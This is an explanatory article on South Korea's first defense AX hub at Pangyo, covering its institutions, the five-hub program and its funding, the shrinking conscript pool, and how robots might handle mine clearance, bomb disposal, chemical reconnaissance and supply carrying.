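# South Korea's defense AI hub at Pangyo

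## What opened at Pangyo in October 2026

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense opened a research center for military artificial intelligence on 12 October 2026 in Pangyo Techno Valley, a technology park in Seongnam, just south of Seoul. Ajou University runs the center with the Army. The center focuses on physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a vehicle. Soldiers, academics and companies are to work there on robots for jobs that now put soldiers in danger. The ministry plans five such centers, which it calls defense AX hubs, and Pangyo was the first to open.

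### The ceremony and the stated purpose

Defense Minister Kang Shin-chul led the opening on a Monday afternoon. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that roughly 150 people from government agencies, universities and defense companies attended. The Ministry of Science and ICT and the Presidential National AI Committee sent representatives. Kang told the guests that the hubs would combine the armed forces' field experience with the technology of universities and industry, and called them "our first step" into a new era of warfare.

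The ministry's press release of the same day, quoted and paraphrased in RIA Novosti's *В Южной Корее создали первую армейскую ИИ-базу* (2026), was more specific. Staff at the hub will collect and store data for physical AI, and developers will use it to train humanoid and multi-legged robots. The ministry wants these robots to carry cargo into dangerous areas, dispose of explosives and clear mines. It expects them to make operations more efficient and reduce the number of soldiers sent on hazardous ones. The Pangyo site is a research center in a business district, not a garrison, as the words "army AI base" in the Russian headline might suggest. The Korean term, 거점, means a foothold or hub.

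A month later, 방 (2026), in *국방혁신기술보안협회, 아주대 군산학 AX 협력센터와 협력*, listed focus areas for the center that are close to the ministry's: building virtual battlefields, training and testing humanoid and multilegged robots, transporting supplies through dangerous areas, and explosives disposal and reconnaissance. The addition is virtual battlefields, which are a means of training robots rather than a task for them.

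The phrase "next-generation combat systems" in Jhoo's headline does not fit any of this very well. Jhoo's article lists the missions as mine clearance, explosive ordnance disposal (finding, making safe and removing bombs, shells and similar devices) and reconnaissance for hazardous chemicals. An army does these tasks in combat as well as behind the lines, but no robot on any of the three lists is meant to attack anything. The phrase fits the wider program better, since the other planned hubs include one for command and control and one for automated target recognition. A second headline from the same afternoon, 오 (2026), *국방부, 첫 '국방 AX 거점' 판교에 개소… "피지컬 AI 허브로*, describes Pangyo more accurately as a "physical AI hub".

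### Names and institutions

AX is the Korean government's abbreviation for "AI transformation". Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Institute of Economic Science and Technology Signs MOU with Army* describes it as a fundamental change in how the military works, across its organizations, weapon systems, logistics and administration. The abbreviation is new enough that the press sometimes gets it wrong. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Safeguard Servicemembers Using Physical AI* spells it out as "AI eXchange".

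A defense AX hub is one of the five sites where a branch of the military, or in one case the Joint Chiefs of Staff, develops AI with universities and companies. Each hub contains a military-industry-academia cooperation center (군·산·학 협력센터), which houses the staff, computers and projects. At Pangyo, the hub and the center are hard to tell apart in practice. Ajou University leads the Ajou University Military-Industry-Academia AX Cooperation Center, as it is formally named, which 방 calls the "Army AX hub center". Noh Byung-hee, an Ajou professor and dean of its graduate school of information and communications technology, heads the center.

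The defense ministry sets the policy and owns the hub program. It administers the hub grants with the Institute of Information and Communications Technology Planning and Evaluation (IITP), a state funding agency. The Agency for Defense Development (ADD), the state's weapons research body, usually works on projects on the scale of the Cheongung-II air defense missile. The missile's developers received commendations when the defense minister visited in April 2026, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Lower Barriers and Ensure Conditions for Unhindered Research* (2026). The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) buys the military's weapons and equipment.

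DAPA also has its own robotics project, which is easy to confuse with Pangyo. Digital Watch's *South Korea selects site for AI defence robotics hub* describes a cluster for AI defense robots in Nonsan, South Chungcheong Province, a city DAPA chose under its 2026 defense innovation cluster program. The Nonsan cluster is not one of the five AX hubs.

### The site

The fullest description of the premises, *국방 기술 개발 10년서 2년으로…성남·판교가 이끈다* (김, 2026), dates from early December 2026. It gives the floor area as about 350 pyeong (roughly 1,160 square meters), which makes Pangyo the largest of the five hubs. Military and civilian researchers have separate areas, and civilian researchers may use military data in a secure zone, a closed computing area.

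The center has eight of Nvidia's B300 graphics processors, chips used to train AI models. One standard Nvidia server of this type holds eight, so the hub's own computing power is modest. The center plans to add more processors in 2027.

The hub's floor area also limits what can be done there. The testing and certification facility planned for Nonsan covers 45,190 square meters, about 39 times as much. The Pangyo space can hold offices, servers and indoor work with robots, but hardly a field trial of mine clearance. An agreement that the Army and Hyundai Motor Group made in August 2026 also suggests that trials will take place elsewhere. Asia Business Daily reported that the Army would try out selected technologies at testbeds within its own units and use the Pangyo hub to analyze the data.

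Noh cares more about the working method than the building. He told a policy forum in Seongnam on 3 December that under the older procedure, the military stated a requirement, and companies and institutes developed and delivered a product. The soldiers who would use it had little chance to take part. At Pangyo, the Army brings a need, the center puts together a team of suitable companies and academics, and soldiers work with that team from an early stage through to a proof of concept, a first trial showing that a technique can work. The soldiers are supposed to learn enough to operate and maintain the technology themselves. Training is therefore part of the hub's purpose, and the grant that funds the cooperation centers is formally a program for training defense AI talent.

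Noh's center has three assigned projects. On 10 November it signed a cooperation agreement with the Defense Innovation Technology Security Association, whose chairman, Jeong Kyeong-doo, is a former defense minister. The association will advise on defense policy and on how to apply and test physical AI on the battlefield, and the two organizations will hold workshops together. 방 reported that Jeong named physical AI, video AI and AI for explosive ordnance disposal as the center's fields and said he hoped the hub would still have a role after its first five years.

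### In what sense Pangyo was "first"

In April 2024, two and a half years before the Pangyo opening, the ministry founded the Defense AI Center at ADD in Daejeon, 139 kilometers south of Seoul. Jhoo's headline, which calls Pangyo the country's "1st defense AI center", is therefore wrong if taken literally. The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence* reports that the Daejeon center has some 110 civilian and military staff. The defense minister at the time, Shin Won-sik, and the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, attended the founding ceremony. The center was part of Defense Innovation 4.0, a plan for a smaller military that would make up for its size with AI and other new technology.

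The Daejeon center was assigned to oversee AI development across the defense sector. It researched battlefield situational awareness (knowing where forces are and what they are doing) and manned-unmanned teaming, in which soldiers and crewed vehicles operate alongside uncrewed machines. Pangyo works only on physical AI, with a short list of tasks for robots.

The larger difference lies in who takes part. The 2024 center belongs to a state weapons laboratory, and its 110 people were its own personnel, civilian and military. At Pangyo a university is the lead institution, the Army is its partner and the source of the requirements, and companies join project by project. (The 150 people at the October ceremony were guests, so the two numbers say nothing about relative size.)

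The hubs partly continue the approach taken in 2024. The Defense AI Center also had the task of bringing civilian AI into the military. On the day it was founded, the defense and science ministries signed a memorandum on using civilian and military facilities to verify research by universities and state institutes. The hubs put a similar idea into practice at separate sites, with universities in a leading role. ADD also remains active in the field. In a July 2026 talk, Kwak Ki-ho, head of its Defense AI Technology Research Institute, called AI transformation a matter of survival for defense (정, 2026, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*).

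Pangyo was also not the Army's first research site at a university or its first AI body. The Army opened its Research Center for Future & Innovation at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in May 2023. KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023) described that center as the first military organization inside a civilian educational or research institution. An Army Artificial Intelligence Center already existed in October 2025, when it signed a cooperation agreement with the company NC AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *NC AI Partners with Army to Accelerate 'Defense AI Innovation'*.

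The combination of a university and a company in a defense AI center also had a recent precedent. Myongji University and the defense AI company SIA opened a "Defense AI Center" in Yongin on 21 August 2026. According to 김 (2026), in *[현장] 명지대-SIA, 국방 AI 센터 출범…"빠른 실전 배치 목표*, the founders wanted to test technology against real military missions instead of leaving it in the laboratory. Noh says nearly the same about Pangyo.

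Pangyo was the first of the five defense AX hubs to open. The Korean report by 오 describes it as the first of five sites that the Joint Chiefs and the services will operate with civilian lead institutions.

### From the 2024 center to the opening

The hub program became public on 18 November 2025, when Ahn Gyu-back, then defense minister, chaired a meeting to review the ministry's AI policy with about 30 officials, including the vice chiefs of staff of each military branch. The Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) lists an "AX hub initiative" among the ministry's short-term projects, along with the training of AI specialists and AX-Sprint, a program to bring AI applications to market quickly. In the longer term, the ministry planned "AI policy staff" to support the minister's decisions and "AI combat staff" to assist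 commanders in the field.

Two concerns from that period carried over to the Pangyo hub. The ministry had been discussing how to give private companies better access to defense data, which the secure zone is meant to provide. Ahn also tied the effort to falling troop numbers, saying that AI was no longer optional for the military.

The choice of Pangyo became apparent on 4 March 2026, when the Army signed a four-party memorandum at the Pangyo Startup Campus to set up an Army AX hub in Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul. The other signatories were a provincial agency for business and technology, the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, and another defense institute. Asia Business Daily gives that institute ADD's full name but the abbreviation KRIT, which belongs to a different body, so it is unclear whether ADD signed.

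The formal launch followed in June. The ministry presented the project for the cooperation centers at a defense data forum in Busan, and 양 (2026) reported in *한남대, 268억 규모 '국방 AI 인재양성사업' 주관기관 선정* that the ministry and IITP had selected Hannam University to equip the centers at all five hubs with common computing infrastructure. Pangyo was one of the two Army sites on the list. Kang, the third defense minister since the Daejeon center was founded, opened the Pangyo center less than four months after that report.

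Pangyo was the only open hub for 16 days, until the city of Seoul held the opening ceremony of the Air Force's AX hub at the Seoul AI Hub on 28 October (Edaily, *서울시·공군, AI 국방 협력 거점 가동…2030년까지 AX 과제 연 5개 발굴*, 2026).

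## How the five hubs are organized and paid for

The five defense AX hubs share a funding program and basic design but differ in their fields and civilian partners. At least three of the five had opened by early December 2026.

| Hub | Military owner | Civilian lead | Specialty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangyo, Seongnam | Army | Ajou University | Physical AI | Opened 12 October |
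| Yangjae, southern Seoul | Air Force | Seoul National University, College of Engineering | Automated target recognition | Opened 28 October |
| Busan | Navy and Marine Corps | Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) | Maritime logistics | Open by 9 November |
| Daejeon | Army | KAIST, for AI development and training | Agentic AI | Due to open in late October; unclear whether it did |
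| Yongsan, central Seoul | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Unclear | Command and control with classified data | Still planned on 12 October; unclear since |

Jhoo listed the specialties on the day the Pangyo hub opened. Command and control covers the systems commanders use to follow a battle and give orders. Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Automated target recognition picks out objects of military interest, such as vehicles, in images and other sensor data. These labels are only a rough guide, because the projects at Yangjae and Busan go beyond them.

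### The hubs beyond Pangyo

According to 서울Pn's *서울시가 판 펼친 ‘공군AX거점’서 K방산 경쟁력 높인다* (2026), the Yangjae hub began as an Air Force center for new AI technology that the city of Seoul brought to its Seoul AI Hub in 2024. The center has since expanded, moved and become the AX hub. The city provided research space, a server room and a secure zone. Seoul National University's engineering college leads the research, and the center has picked AI start-ups to work on three models, one each for drafting battle plans, identifying targets and tracking moving targets.

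The company Funzin (펀진) is building the battle-planning model. Its president, Kim Deuk-hwa, told 서울Pn that the model should help commanders reassign missions quickly as the fighting changes, and that the goal is to cut decision time to a few seconds. The plan is to field the models by 2030. At the opening, the Air Force chief of staff, Son Seok-rak, said he would concentrate on developing "AI that fights". Yangjae's work is therefore much closer to combat than Pangyo's robots for mine clearance and cargo.

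UNIST, based in Ulsan, another southeastern city, leads the research at the Busan hub. Its VIP Lab announced that it would lead the "Military-Industry-Academia Cooperation Center (Gyeongsang)" for five years. Gyeongsang is the region around both cities. The local broadcaster KNN reported on 9 November that the hub had opened at the Busan IT Industry Promotion Agency, but did not give the opening date (*부산에 해군-해병대 국방 AX 거점 들어서*, 2026). It also reported a 6 November agreement between the city, the Navy and DAPA on AI for ships.

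UNIST had already issued a public call in August for companies to join three projects (UNIST, *공동연구개발기관(참여기업) 모집 공고*, 2026). Only one, an AI "item manager" for military supplies, fits the maritime logistics label. Another improves a language model that retrieves passages from doctrine, manuals, laws and court rulings before it answers a question. The third is a decision-support system for the Navy called Ender's Foundry.

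At Daejeon, Army headquarters runs the hub, KAIST develops AI and teaches, and Hannam University supplies the secure zone and the servers, according to 아시아뉴스통신's *대전시-육군, 방산 인공지능 전환 협력체계 구축* (2026). The hub's home is part of a former police station in Munpyeong-dong. A cooperative of local defense companies proposed the site, and the city settled on it after talks with the Army. On 28 September, renovation was still under way and the city was aiming for an opening at the end of October. (ADD's Defense AI Center, also in Daejeon, is a separate institution.)

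The plans for the Yongsan hub are the least clear of the five. Jhoo reports that the hub will use classified military data but names no university or company that will work there. That data will probably make Yongsan the hardest hub to open to civilian researchers.

### Shared infrastructure, separate research

Hannam University equips all five cooperation centers and runs their shared infrastructure, while a different institution leads the research at each hub.

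Hannam heads a consortium whose other members, according to 양, are the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the telecommunications company KT and the company MRO Defense (MROD). *한남대, 268억원 규모 ‘국방 AX 거점’ 사업 선정* (박, 2026) gives the fullest list of Hannam's duties. The university sets up and operates the centers' premises and systems, including servers with Nvidia processors and a software platform for developing, training and running AI models. It also prepares data, advises project teams on technology, runs a council of military, industry and university members, and helps train staff from defense companies and the military to use generative AI.

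This saves each research lead from buying its own servers and building its own secure zone, and common equipment should make it easier to move a method from one hub to another. But all five hubs depend on one consortium, so a delay at Hannam could hold up every site. In practice, the work is also divided less consistently than planned. 서울Pn credits the city of Seoul with the server room and secure zone at Yangjae, while Hannam is responsible for supplying the servers and secure zone at Daejeon.

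UNIST's call sets out each party's role in the research layer. UNIST manages the work, plans the technology and teaches AI to military personnel. The Navy and Marine Corps say what they need, provide data and a place for trials, and check the results. The companies develop the technology with UNIST and the military. The call describes this as a joint research project, not a service contract under which a company delivers a product.

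Companies that UNIST selects become official research partners through an amendment to its agreement with IITP. Companies can apply alone or as a group, and for more than one project. Foreign companies and the Korean subsidiaries of foreign companies cannot apply. UNIST leads the center for five years, but the partnership covers only 2026, so the partner companies may change from year to year.

### The money

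Hannam's consortium is to receive 26.8 billion won over five years, up to 2030. Split evenly among the five hubs, that would be 5.36 billion won each, or about 1.07 billion won a year.

The payments are larger at the start, however. Hannam gets 10 billion won in the first year, or 2 billion won per hub. The remaining 16.8 billion won is spread over four years, an average of 4.2 billion won a year, or 840 million won per hub. A large first payment makes sense for a grant that has to cover fitting out rooms and buying servers, but it leaves less for later upgrades. Unless someone else pays for the processors that Pangyo wants to add in 2027, the money will have to come out of the smaller payments.

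Hannam's grant covers infrastructure and operations. UNIST won separate funding from the same program for the research at Busan, and Ajou presumably has a similar grant for Pangyo. Neither 김 nor 방 gives an amount for Ajou, so the best available guide to the scale of research funding is the Busan call. It offers companies 400 million won of state money in 2026: 150 million won each for the logistics and language-model projects, and 100 million won for Ender's Foundry. This excludes UNIST's own research costs. Pangyo's costs may be quite different, since robots need hardware and space for trials.

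Companies at Busan also have to contribute. The state pays at most 75 percent of a project's cost for small companies and for medium-sized ones with average sales below 300 billion won, 70 percent for other medium-sized companies, and 50 percent for large companies and public corporations. A small company that receives the full 150 million won for one project must therefore add at least 50 million won. A tenth of that, 5 million won, must be cash, and the rest can be staff time or equipment. A large company would have to add at least 150 million won, including at least 22.5 million won in cash.

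These budgets are small, and the first round was very short. UNIST planned to choose the companies in early September and start work that month, but the funding period ends on 31 December. According to the call, the research takes place in the Busan hub's secure zone, and KNN reported the hub's opening on 9 November. Unless the zone was usable before then, the companies had about seven weeks to work there. That may be enough time to adapt an existing language model to new documents, but it is not much time to build a decision-support system for a navy.

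DAPA's regional defense clusters are a separate, larger program that includes the robotics project in Nonsan. Australian Defence Magazine's *ADM Eyes on Asia* (2026) reports that successful candidates could receive up to 49 billion won in national and local money. Jeonbuk, one of the winners, promised to match a national contribution of roughly 24.5 billion won, for a total of about 49 billion, so the ceiling seems to apply to each cluster. A single cluster could therefore receive nearly twice as much as Hannam gets for all five hubs. In Nonsan, the city and the province alone pledged 25.4 billion won. The comparison is not exact, since Nonsan's plan includes a large testing center and Hannam's total leaves out the research grants. Still, the hubs are fairly cheap. They can pay for prototypes and shared computers, but Hannam's grant would cover little of the cost of equipping Army units with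 robots.

### A program for training specialists

The program behind both layers is formally called the 2026 Defense AI Talent Training Program. 박 describes its purpose as systematically training defense AI specialists with practical skills, in cooperation with universities and companies. UNIST's call first lists developing, testing and fielding AI based on defense data, then training people who understand both the military's needs and civilian AI.

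The order matters for how the government will judge the hubs. A training program can succeed by producing capable people even if none of its prototypes reaches a military unit. The number of soldiers who take part, or of graduates who go on to work in defense, would be an obvious measure of success. Pangyo could meet targets like these more easily than it could build a working mine-clearing robot.

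The training is more than a label for the budget office, though. Soldiers at Pangyo are to learn by working on the projects, so even a failed one could leave behind officers who know how to specify an AI system, test it and recognize when it is not good enough. Those skills would be useful to an army that expects to buy a lot of AI.

UNIST's scoring system for companies gives some idea of one hub's priorities. Out of 100 points, the research plan counts for 25, a company's record and capability in defense work for 25, and its AI capability for 20. Security, the arrangements for working with UNIST and the military, and the prospects for fielding or selling the result count for 10 each. Applicants with fewer than 60 points are eliminated. Training earns no points, which is reasonable because UNIST provides it. The weight on defense experience is harder to reconcile with the aim of bringing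 in civilian technology, because it favors companies that already work for the military. However, UNIST uses these rules to choose partners, and IITP may use quite different ones to judge the hub leads.

### Why Pangyo, and what Seongnam adds

The case for Pangyo rests on its companies. Jhoo describes the technology park as a dense concentration of large technology firms, start-ups and research facilities, and 김 also links the hub to the AI companies in the area. The hub forms a new team for each Army request, so it needs many companies nearby. To help it find suitable partners for each request, it is also expanding a council called AX 100+, which has five divisions for different parts of physical AI. The Army's other hub, in Daejeon, has KAIST as its main technical partner.

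The city of Seongnam wants to build a defense industry on the same base. At the policy forum on 3 December, Mayor Shin Sang-jin presented a plan for a cluster that would connect large defense companies with the city's AI and software firms. A month earlier, the city had signed an agreement with LIG D&A, a large defense company, for a research and development complex on about 60,000 square meters in Siheung-dong. Construction is due to start in 2028, and LIG D&A has agreed to move its headquarters to Seongnam within a year of the complex's completion. Shin also said he would like Hanwha Aerospace to work with local firms, but 김 reports no agreement with the company.

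A large contractor nearby could help the hub's smaller partners. A robotics start-up may complete a proof of concept at Pangyo but still lack the factory, certificates and military contracting experience it needs to supply the Army. But if construction starts in 2028 and takes two years, the complex will be ready only as the hub's first five years end.

Help from the Seongnam Industry Promotion Agency should come sooner. The agency plans to give local companies expert advice on the rules and procedures of the defense market. It also wants to find them partners for joint development and trials and help them sell proven technology in South Korea and abroad.

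Seongnam thus mostly supports the companies around the hub. 김 mentions no city money for the hub itself, whereas Seoul provided the rooms at Yangjae. Daejeon is supporting both its hub and local companies. The hub is part of a planned defense AX cluster on the old police site, where the city will first set up testing facilities and later convert the main building into a support center for defense companies. The two cities with Army hubs may compete for some of the same firms.

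### Funding after 2030

The known commitments end around 2030. Hannam's grant runs to 2030, and UNIST's five years at Busan should end at about the same time. Seoul has promised to help the Yangjae hub find five new projects a year until 2030.

Jeong Kyeong-doo said in November that he hoped the Pangyo center would outlast its first five years, but this is weak evidence that the ministry will pay for a second term. As a former minister, he no longer has a say over the budget, and his association has an interest in keeping the center, its new partner, open.

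A hub without a new grant would still have its servers, by then four or five years old, but it would need other money for staff, upkeep and research. City governments could provide this money, since Seoul and Daejeon already support their hubs. The armed services could also pay, but they would have to fund the hubs from their regular budgets.

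## The troop shortage and the tasks meant for robots

The ministry wants to finish the first of three rounds of troop cuts by 2030, around the time the hubs' grants end. Too few young men are reaching military age to keep the armed forces at their present size, and robots are part of the ministry's response. But of the four tasks announced for Pangyo's robots, only carrying supplies belongs to a field that employs many soldiers. The other three (mine clearance, explosive ordnance disposal and chemical reconnaissance) are dangerous jobs that occupy few.

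### Fewer soldiers and fewer 20-year-olds

South Korea had about 620,000 active troops in 2017 and about 450,000 in July 2025, according to 김 (2026), in *[K-국방 AX] MDL 남쪽 10m의 경고…줄어드는 병력, 다가온 위협*. That is a loss of more than a quarter. The ministry published the lower figure in August 2025, when it reported a 20 percent fall in six years (Arab News, *South Korea’s military has shrunk by 20% in six years*, 2025), from 563,000 troops in 2019 (Voice of Nigeria, *South Korea’s Military Shrinks by 20% Amid Population Decline*). The 2022 figure in the table below comes from the ministry's white paper, as cited in the National Assembly Library's *데이터로 보는 병역자원* (2023).

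송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다①]병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, cites ministry figures for the number of 20-year-old men available for service in 2019, 2022, 2035 and 2043. The column by 김 gives figures for 2025 and 2040, but these cover all 20-year-old men.

| Year | Active troops | Men aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 620,000 | – |
| 2019 | 563,000 | 332,000 |
| 2022 | 500,000 | 257,000 |
| 2025 | 450,000 | 230,000 |
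| 2035 | – | 228,000 (projected) |
| 2040 | 350,000 (planned) | 140,000 (projected) |
| 2043 | – | 120,000 (projected) |

The number of 20-year-old men fell by almost a third between 2019 and 2025. It should stay nearly level until 2035, then fall by almost half by 2043. These projections are fairly safe, since the men who will turn 20 in 2043 were born in 2023. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) mentions about 118,000 newborns that year, presumably boys only, which fits the ministry's figure of 120,000. Fewer will become conscripts, because some will fail the medical examination, do alternative service or become officers.

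The hubs have some time, because a robot that passed its first trials by 2030 could still reach units before the steepest part of the decline.

On 5 August 2026 the ministry presented President Lee Jae-myung with its plan for a smaller force. 뉴스토마토's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026) reports that the plan would cut about 100,000 of some 450,000 active troops by 2040, in five-year steps. Wikitree's *“이등병 사라진다”…근본부터 확 바뀌는 한국 군대* (2026) puts the present force at 480,000 and the cut at 130,000. Either cut would leave about 350,000.

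That target is roughly the force size the birth rate would impose anyway. Yang's *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year* reported an older forecast of 350,000 to 365,000 troops in 2040 if conscription stayed as it was. Some newer forecasts are in the high 200,000s, so even 350,000 may be hard to reach. In early October the plan still needed approval from the Defense Reform Committee and the president.

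### Mine clearance

Two mines exploded on 21 September 2026 while soldiers were opening a new search path in the western part of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip of land between the two Koreas. The first injured an engineer sergeant at the head of the group. The second severely wounded the search battalion's commander as he went to help, according to 김 (2026), in *DMZ서 2차례 터졌다… “北 지뢰 여부 조사*. The commander reportedly lost a foot. The Korea Times' *3 military officers injured in suspected landmine explosion during operation at DMZ* (2026) reported that three people were injured in all and that a helicopter took two of them to hospital.

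On 5 October, the Joint Chiefs of Staff announced their final finding that North Korean plastic antipersonnel mines had caused the injuries, according to 구 (2026), *軍, DMZ 사고 '북한 지뢰' 최종 결론…지뢰 제거 착수*. Both explosions took place about ten meters south of the Military Demarcation Line, the actual border inside the DMZ. Soldiers at the scene said the mines had been 5 to 10 centimeters deep, and investigators found another at about 3 centimeters. The United Nations Command, which supervises the armistice on the southern side, judged that someone had placed that mine deliberately at least a year earlier.

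The number of additional mines is uncertain. South Korea's military estimates that the North has laid about 960,000 mines in and around the DMZ since 2024, according to 서울신문's *북한, 작정했나…“2년새 DMZ에 ‘지뢰 96만발’ 매설 추정* (2026). The headline of 이 (2026), *MDL이남에 수백발 北지뢰 매설"..DMZ내 지뢰 200만발 묻혀*, gives a total of two million in the DMZ.

Most of the new mines are presumably north of the line, where no South Korean robot will work in peacetime. The number relevant to the Army is much smaller. At a parliamentary audit on 7 October, the lawmaker Yu Yong-weon claimed that there were several hundred or more North Korean mines south of the line. That figure excludes the South's own minefields.

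Soldiers still search for mines largely on foot. They sweep the ground with a detector, probe suspicious spots by hand, and mark or destroy what they find. Conventional metal detectors respond poorly to plastic mines, which contain very little metal, and thick undergrowth hides disturbed soil. The work is also slow. When about 40 people returned to the blast site on 27 September, they searched and widened the path from nine in the morning until sunset, but got only as far as the area next to the explosions. Some of them were investigators and United Nations Command staff (박, 2026, *군·유엔사, DMZ 지뢰 폭발 추정 현장조사…“안전 문제로 종료, 추후 재시행*), so not all of them were clearing mines.

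A robot that took over mine detection would first need a better sensor, such as ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio waves into the soil and picks up reflections from buried objects, including plastic ones. Stones, roots and wet patches also reflect the waves, so software has to distinguish them from mines. The robot would also need to know its position to within centimeters and record which ground it had covered, because missing even one strip would make the path unsafe for the soldiers who follow.

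Destroying a mine is mechanically simpler than finding one. The military blew up the North Korean mines on 5 October, its first such operation south of the Military Demarcation Line since the North began fortifying the border in April 2024, according to 박 (2026), in *北 요새화에 물리적 맞대응… “MDL이남 모든 北지뢰 없앨 것*. A robot could do the same by setting an explosive charge next to the mine and backing away, which requires a simple arm rather than a humanlike hand.

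Legs would help on the steep, wooded ground of the DMZ, where a four-legged robot can step over roots and rocks that would stop a small tracked vehicle. On open, level ground, a heavy armored vehicle with rollers or chains clears a lane through a minefield much faster. Legs do not protect the robot from mines. An antipersonnel mine goes off under the weight of a person's foot, and a robot big enough to carry a radar may well be heavy enough to set one off.

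The Army could accept that loss. If a machine had been at the front on 21 September, the sergeant might not have been hurt, and the commander would then have had no one to rescue.

Funding also limits mine clearance. The ministry cut its mine-clearance budget by 43 percent over five years, according to ministry data obtained by the newspaper Hankook Ilbo and summarized in *'지뢰 제거' 예산 5년 동안 50%나 삭감...국방부가 내놓은 '해명'* (김, 2026). A robot would speed up the work only if the ministry also paid for more clearance.

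### Explosive ordnance disposal

An EOD team usually deals with one object at a time, such as an old shell on a building site, a dud on a firing range or a suspicious package. A technician identifies it, often with X-ray images, and decides whether to move it, break it apart or blow it up in place. The technician may not be able to see that a corroded fuze will react to a slight knock, or that a bomb was built to explode when handled. A protective suit helps against fragments but does little for a person leaning over a large shell.

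Armies and police forces have used remote-controlled robots for this work for decades. Most run on tracks and carry cameras and a single arm. Pangyo's robots would therefore have to improve on machines that already keep people at a safe distance from many bombs.

One possible improvement is software that compares a rusty, half-buried object with images of known munitions and suggests what it is, though a wrong answer could be worse than none. A robot also needs force sensors and has to limit its own grip, because an operator working through a camera cannot feel how hard the gripper is pressing.

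The case for hands is stronger in bomb disposal than in any of the other tasks. Bags, doors, car trunks and electrical devices are made for human fingers, and a robot with two capable hands could hold an object steady while opening or cutting it. Legs help on stairs and in rubble, but a humanoid has to keep adjusting its posture to stay balanced and might fall on the bomb, whereas a tracked robot stays still while its arm works. The best design may be two good arms on a tracked base, which is neither a humanoid nor a multi-legged robot.

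### Chemical reconnaissance

Work with hazardous chemicals may be the least settled of the four tasks. Jhoo names it as a target for Pangyo's robots, but 방 lists only "reconnaissance" and explosives disposal.

Soldiers who look for chemical agents work from sealed vehicles or go in on foot with masks, suits and handheld detectors. They identify the substance, determine how far it has spread, and bring back samples for laboratory testing. A very small dose of a nerve agent can kill if it is inhaled or absorbed through the skin, so a torn glove is a serious accident. The suits also trap body heat, which limits how long soldiers can work in them.

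A robot has neither problem. It could stay in a contaminated area until its battery ran low. The detectors it needs already exist, so its main job would be to carry them to the right places, move slowly enough for each one to draw in air, and combine the readings with the wind direction to map the edge of the contaminated area. It would need an arm to collect soil or liquid. Soldiers would still have to decontaminate the robot afterward, which is easier with a smooth, closed body than with dozens of exposed joints.

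Robots need legs mainly in buildings, basements and tunnels, since wheels are good enough on roads and in open country. South Korean and American troops rehearsed for such a setting in a 2025 exercise at Paju, near the border, using crewed and uncrewed systems together to scout and secure a facility for weapons of mass destruction. A four-legged robot could climb the stairs of a building like that ahead of the soldiers. A humanoid could also turn a valve or open a cabinet, but it would be expensive to use one just to carry a gas detector.

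### Carrying supplies into dangerous areas

Trucks carry most of an army's food, water, ammunition and fuel. Where the road ends or a truck would draw fire, soldiers carry the loads themselves. Drivers and carriers are easy targets because they use the same few routes, and a soldier with a heavy pack moves slowly and has trouble taking cover.

A supply robot has to find a passable route, avoid obstacles and people, and keep its balance as the load shifts. It must also navigate without satellites, since North Korea repeatedly jammed GPS signals near the western sea border in 2024, disrupting ships and civilian aircraft. Cameras and laser scanners can help it work out its position from the terrain, although snow, dust or darkness makes this harder. If it loses radio contact with its operator, it has to finish the trip, wait or turn back by itself.

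Wheeled and tracked vehicles have a large advantage for carrying cargo. At a trade show in Seoul in August, Song saw a multipurpose uncrewed vehicle, probably Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, that can carry more than 450 kilograms. Four-legged robots small enough for soldiers to handle carry a few tens of kilograms at most, so a unit would need ten or more to replace one such vehicle. They make sense for the last few hundred meters, up a slope or over rubble. Robots with hands would be useful at either end of the trip, where somebody has to load and unload boxes of different shapes.

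### How many soldiers could robots replace?

The ministry's plan changes the makeup of the force as well as its size. Enlisted soldiers, mostly conscripts, now make up 60 percent of the active force, and officers and sergeants 40 percent. By 2040 the shares would be 37 and 63 percent. As the force shrinks from 450,000 to 350,000, it would lose about 140,000 enlisted soldiers and gain about 40,000 officers and sergeants.

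Using robots for mine clearance and bomb disposal can make up very little of that difference. Specialists in engineer units and small disposal teams do this work, and most of them would still be needed to direct even a perfect robot. Robots can, however, prevent deaths and injuries. This is the core of the case made by 김, who served in uniform for 31 years and now heads a defense research center at Sungkyunkwan University. He wants machines to enter dangerous ground first, with people making decisions a step behind them. He also links safety to the shortage, since a smaller army cannot quickly replace an experienced scout or sergeant. That is true, but it concerns a handful of people a year, while the active force is to lose about 100,000 over 14 years.

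The ministry expects automation to save the most troops on the front line, where it wants to cut the number of soldiers on guard from about 22,000 to 6,000 by around 2040. AI would watch for unusual activity and mobile units would respond, so soldiers would no longer have to line the fence. This would free about 16,000 people, roughly a sixth of the planned reduction. The plan depends mainly on cameras, sensors and fast-moving troops, and hardly at all on humanoids.

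Logistics is the other large field. Every unit needs people to drive, store, load and hand out supplies, in peacetime as well as in war. On 7 August 2026, the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA), a state body that promotes the robot industry, met General Kim Ho-bok. He heads the Army's Second Operational Command, which is responsible for the rear of the country. *KIRIA-육군 제2작전사령관, 국방분야 피지컬 AI기반 로봇전환 확산 간담회* (정, 2026) reports that they discussed using more robots in logistics and supply. Both sides agreed that robots should assist with repetitive and physically demanding work because the number of recruits is falling.

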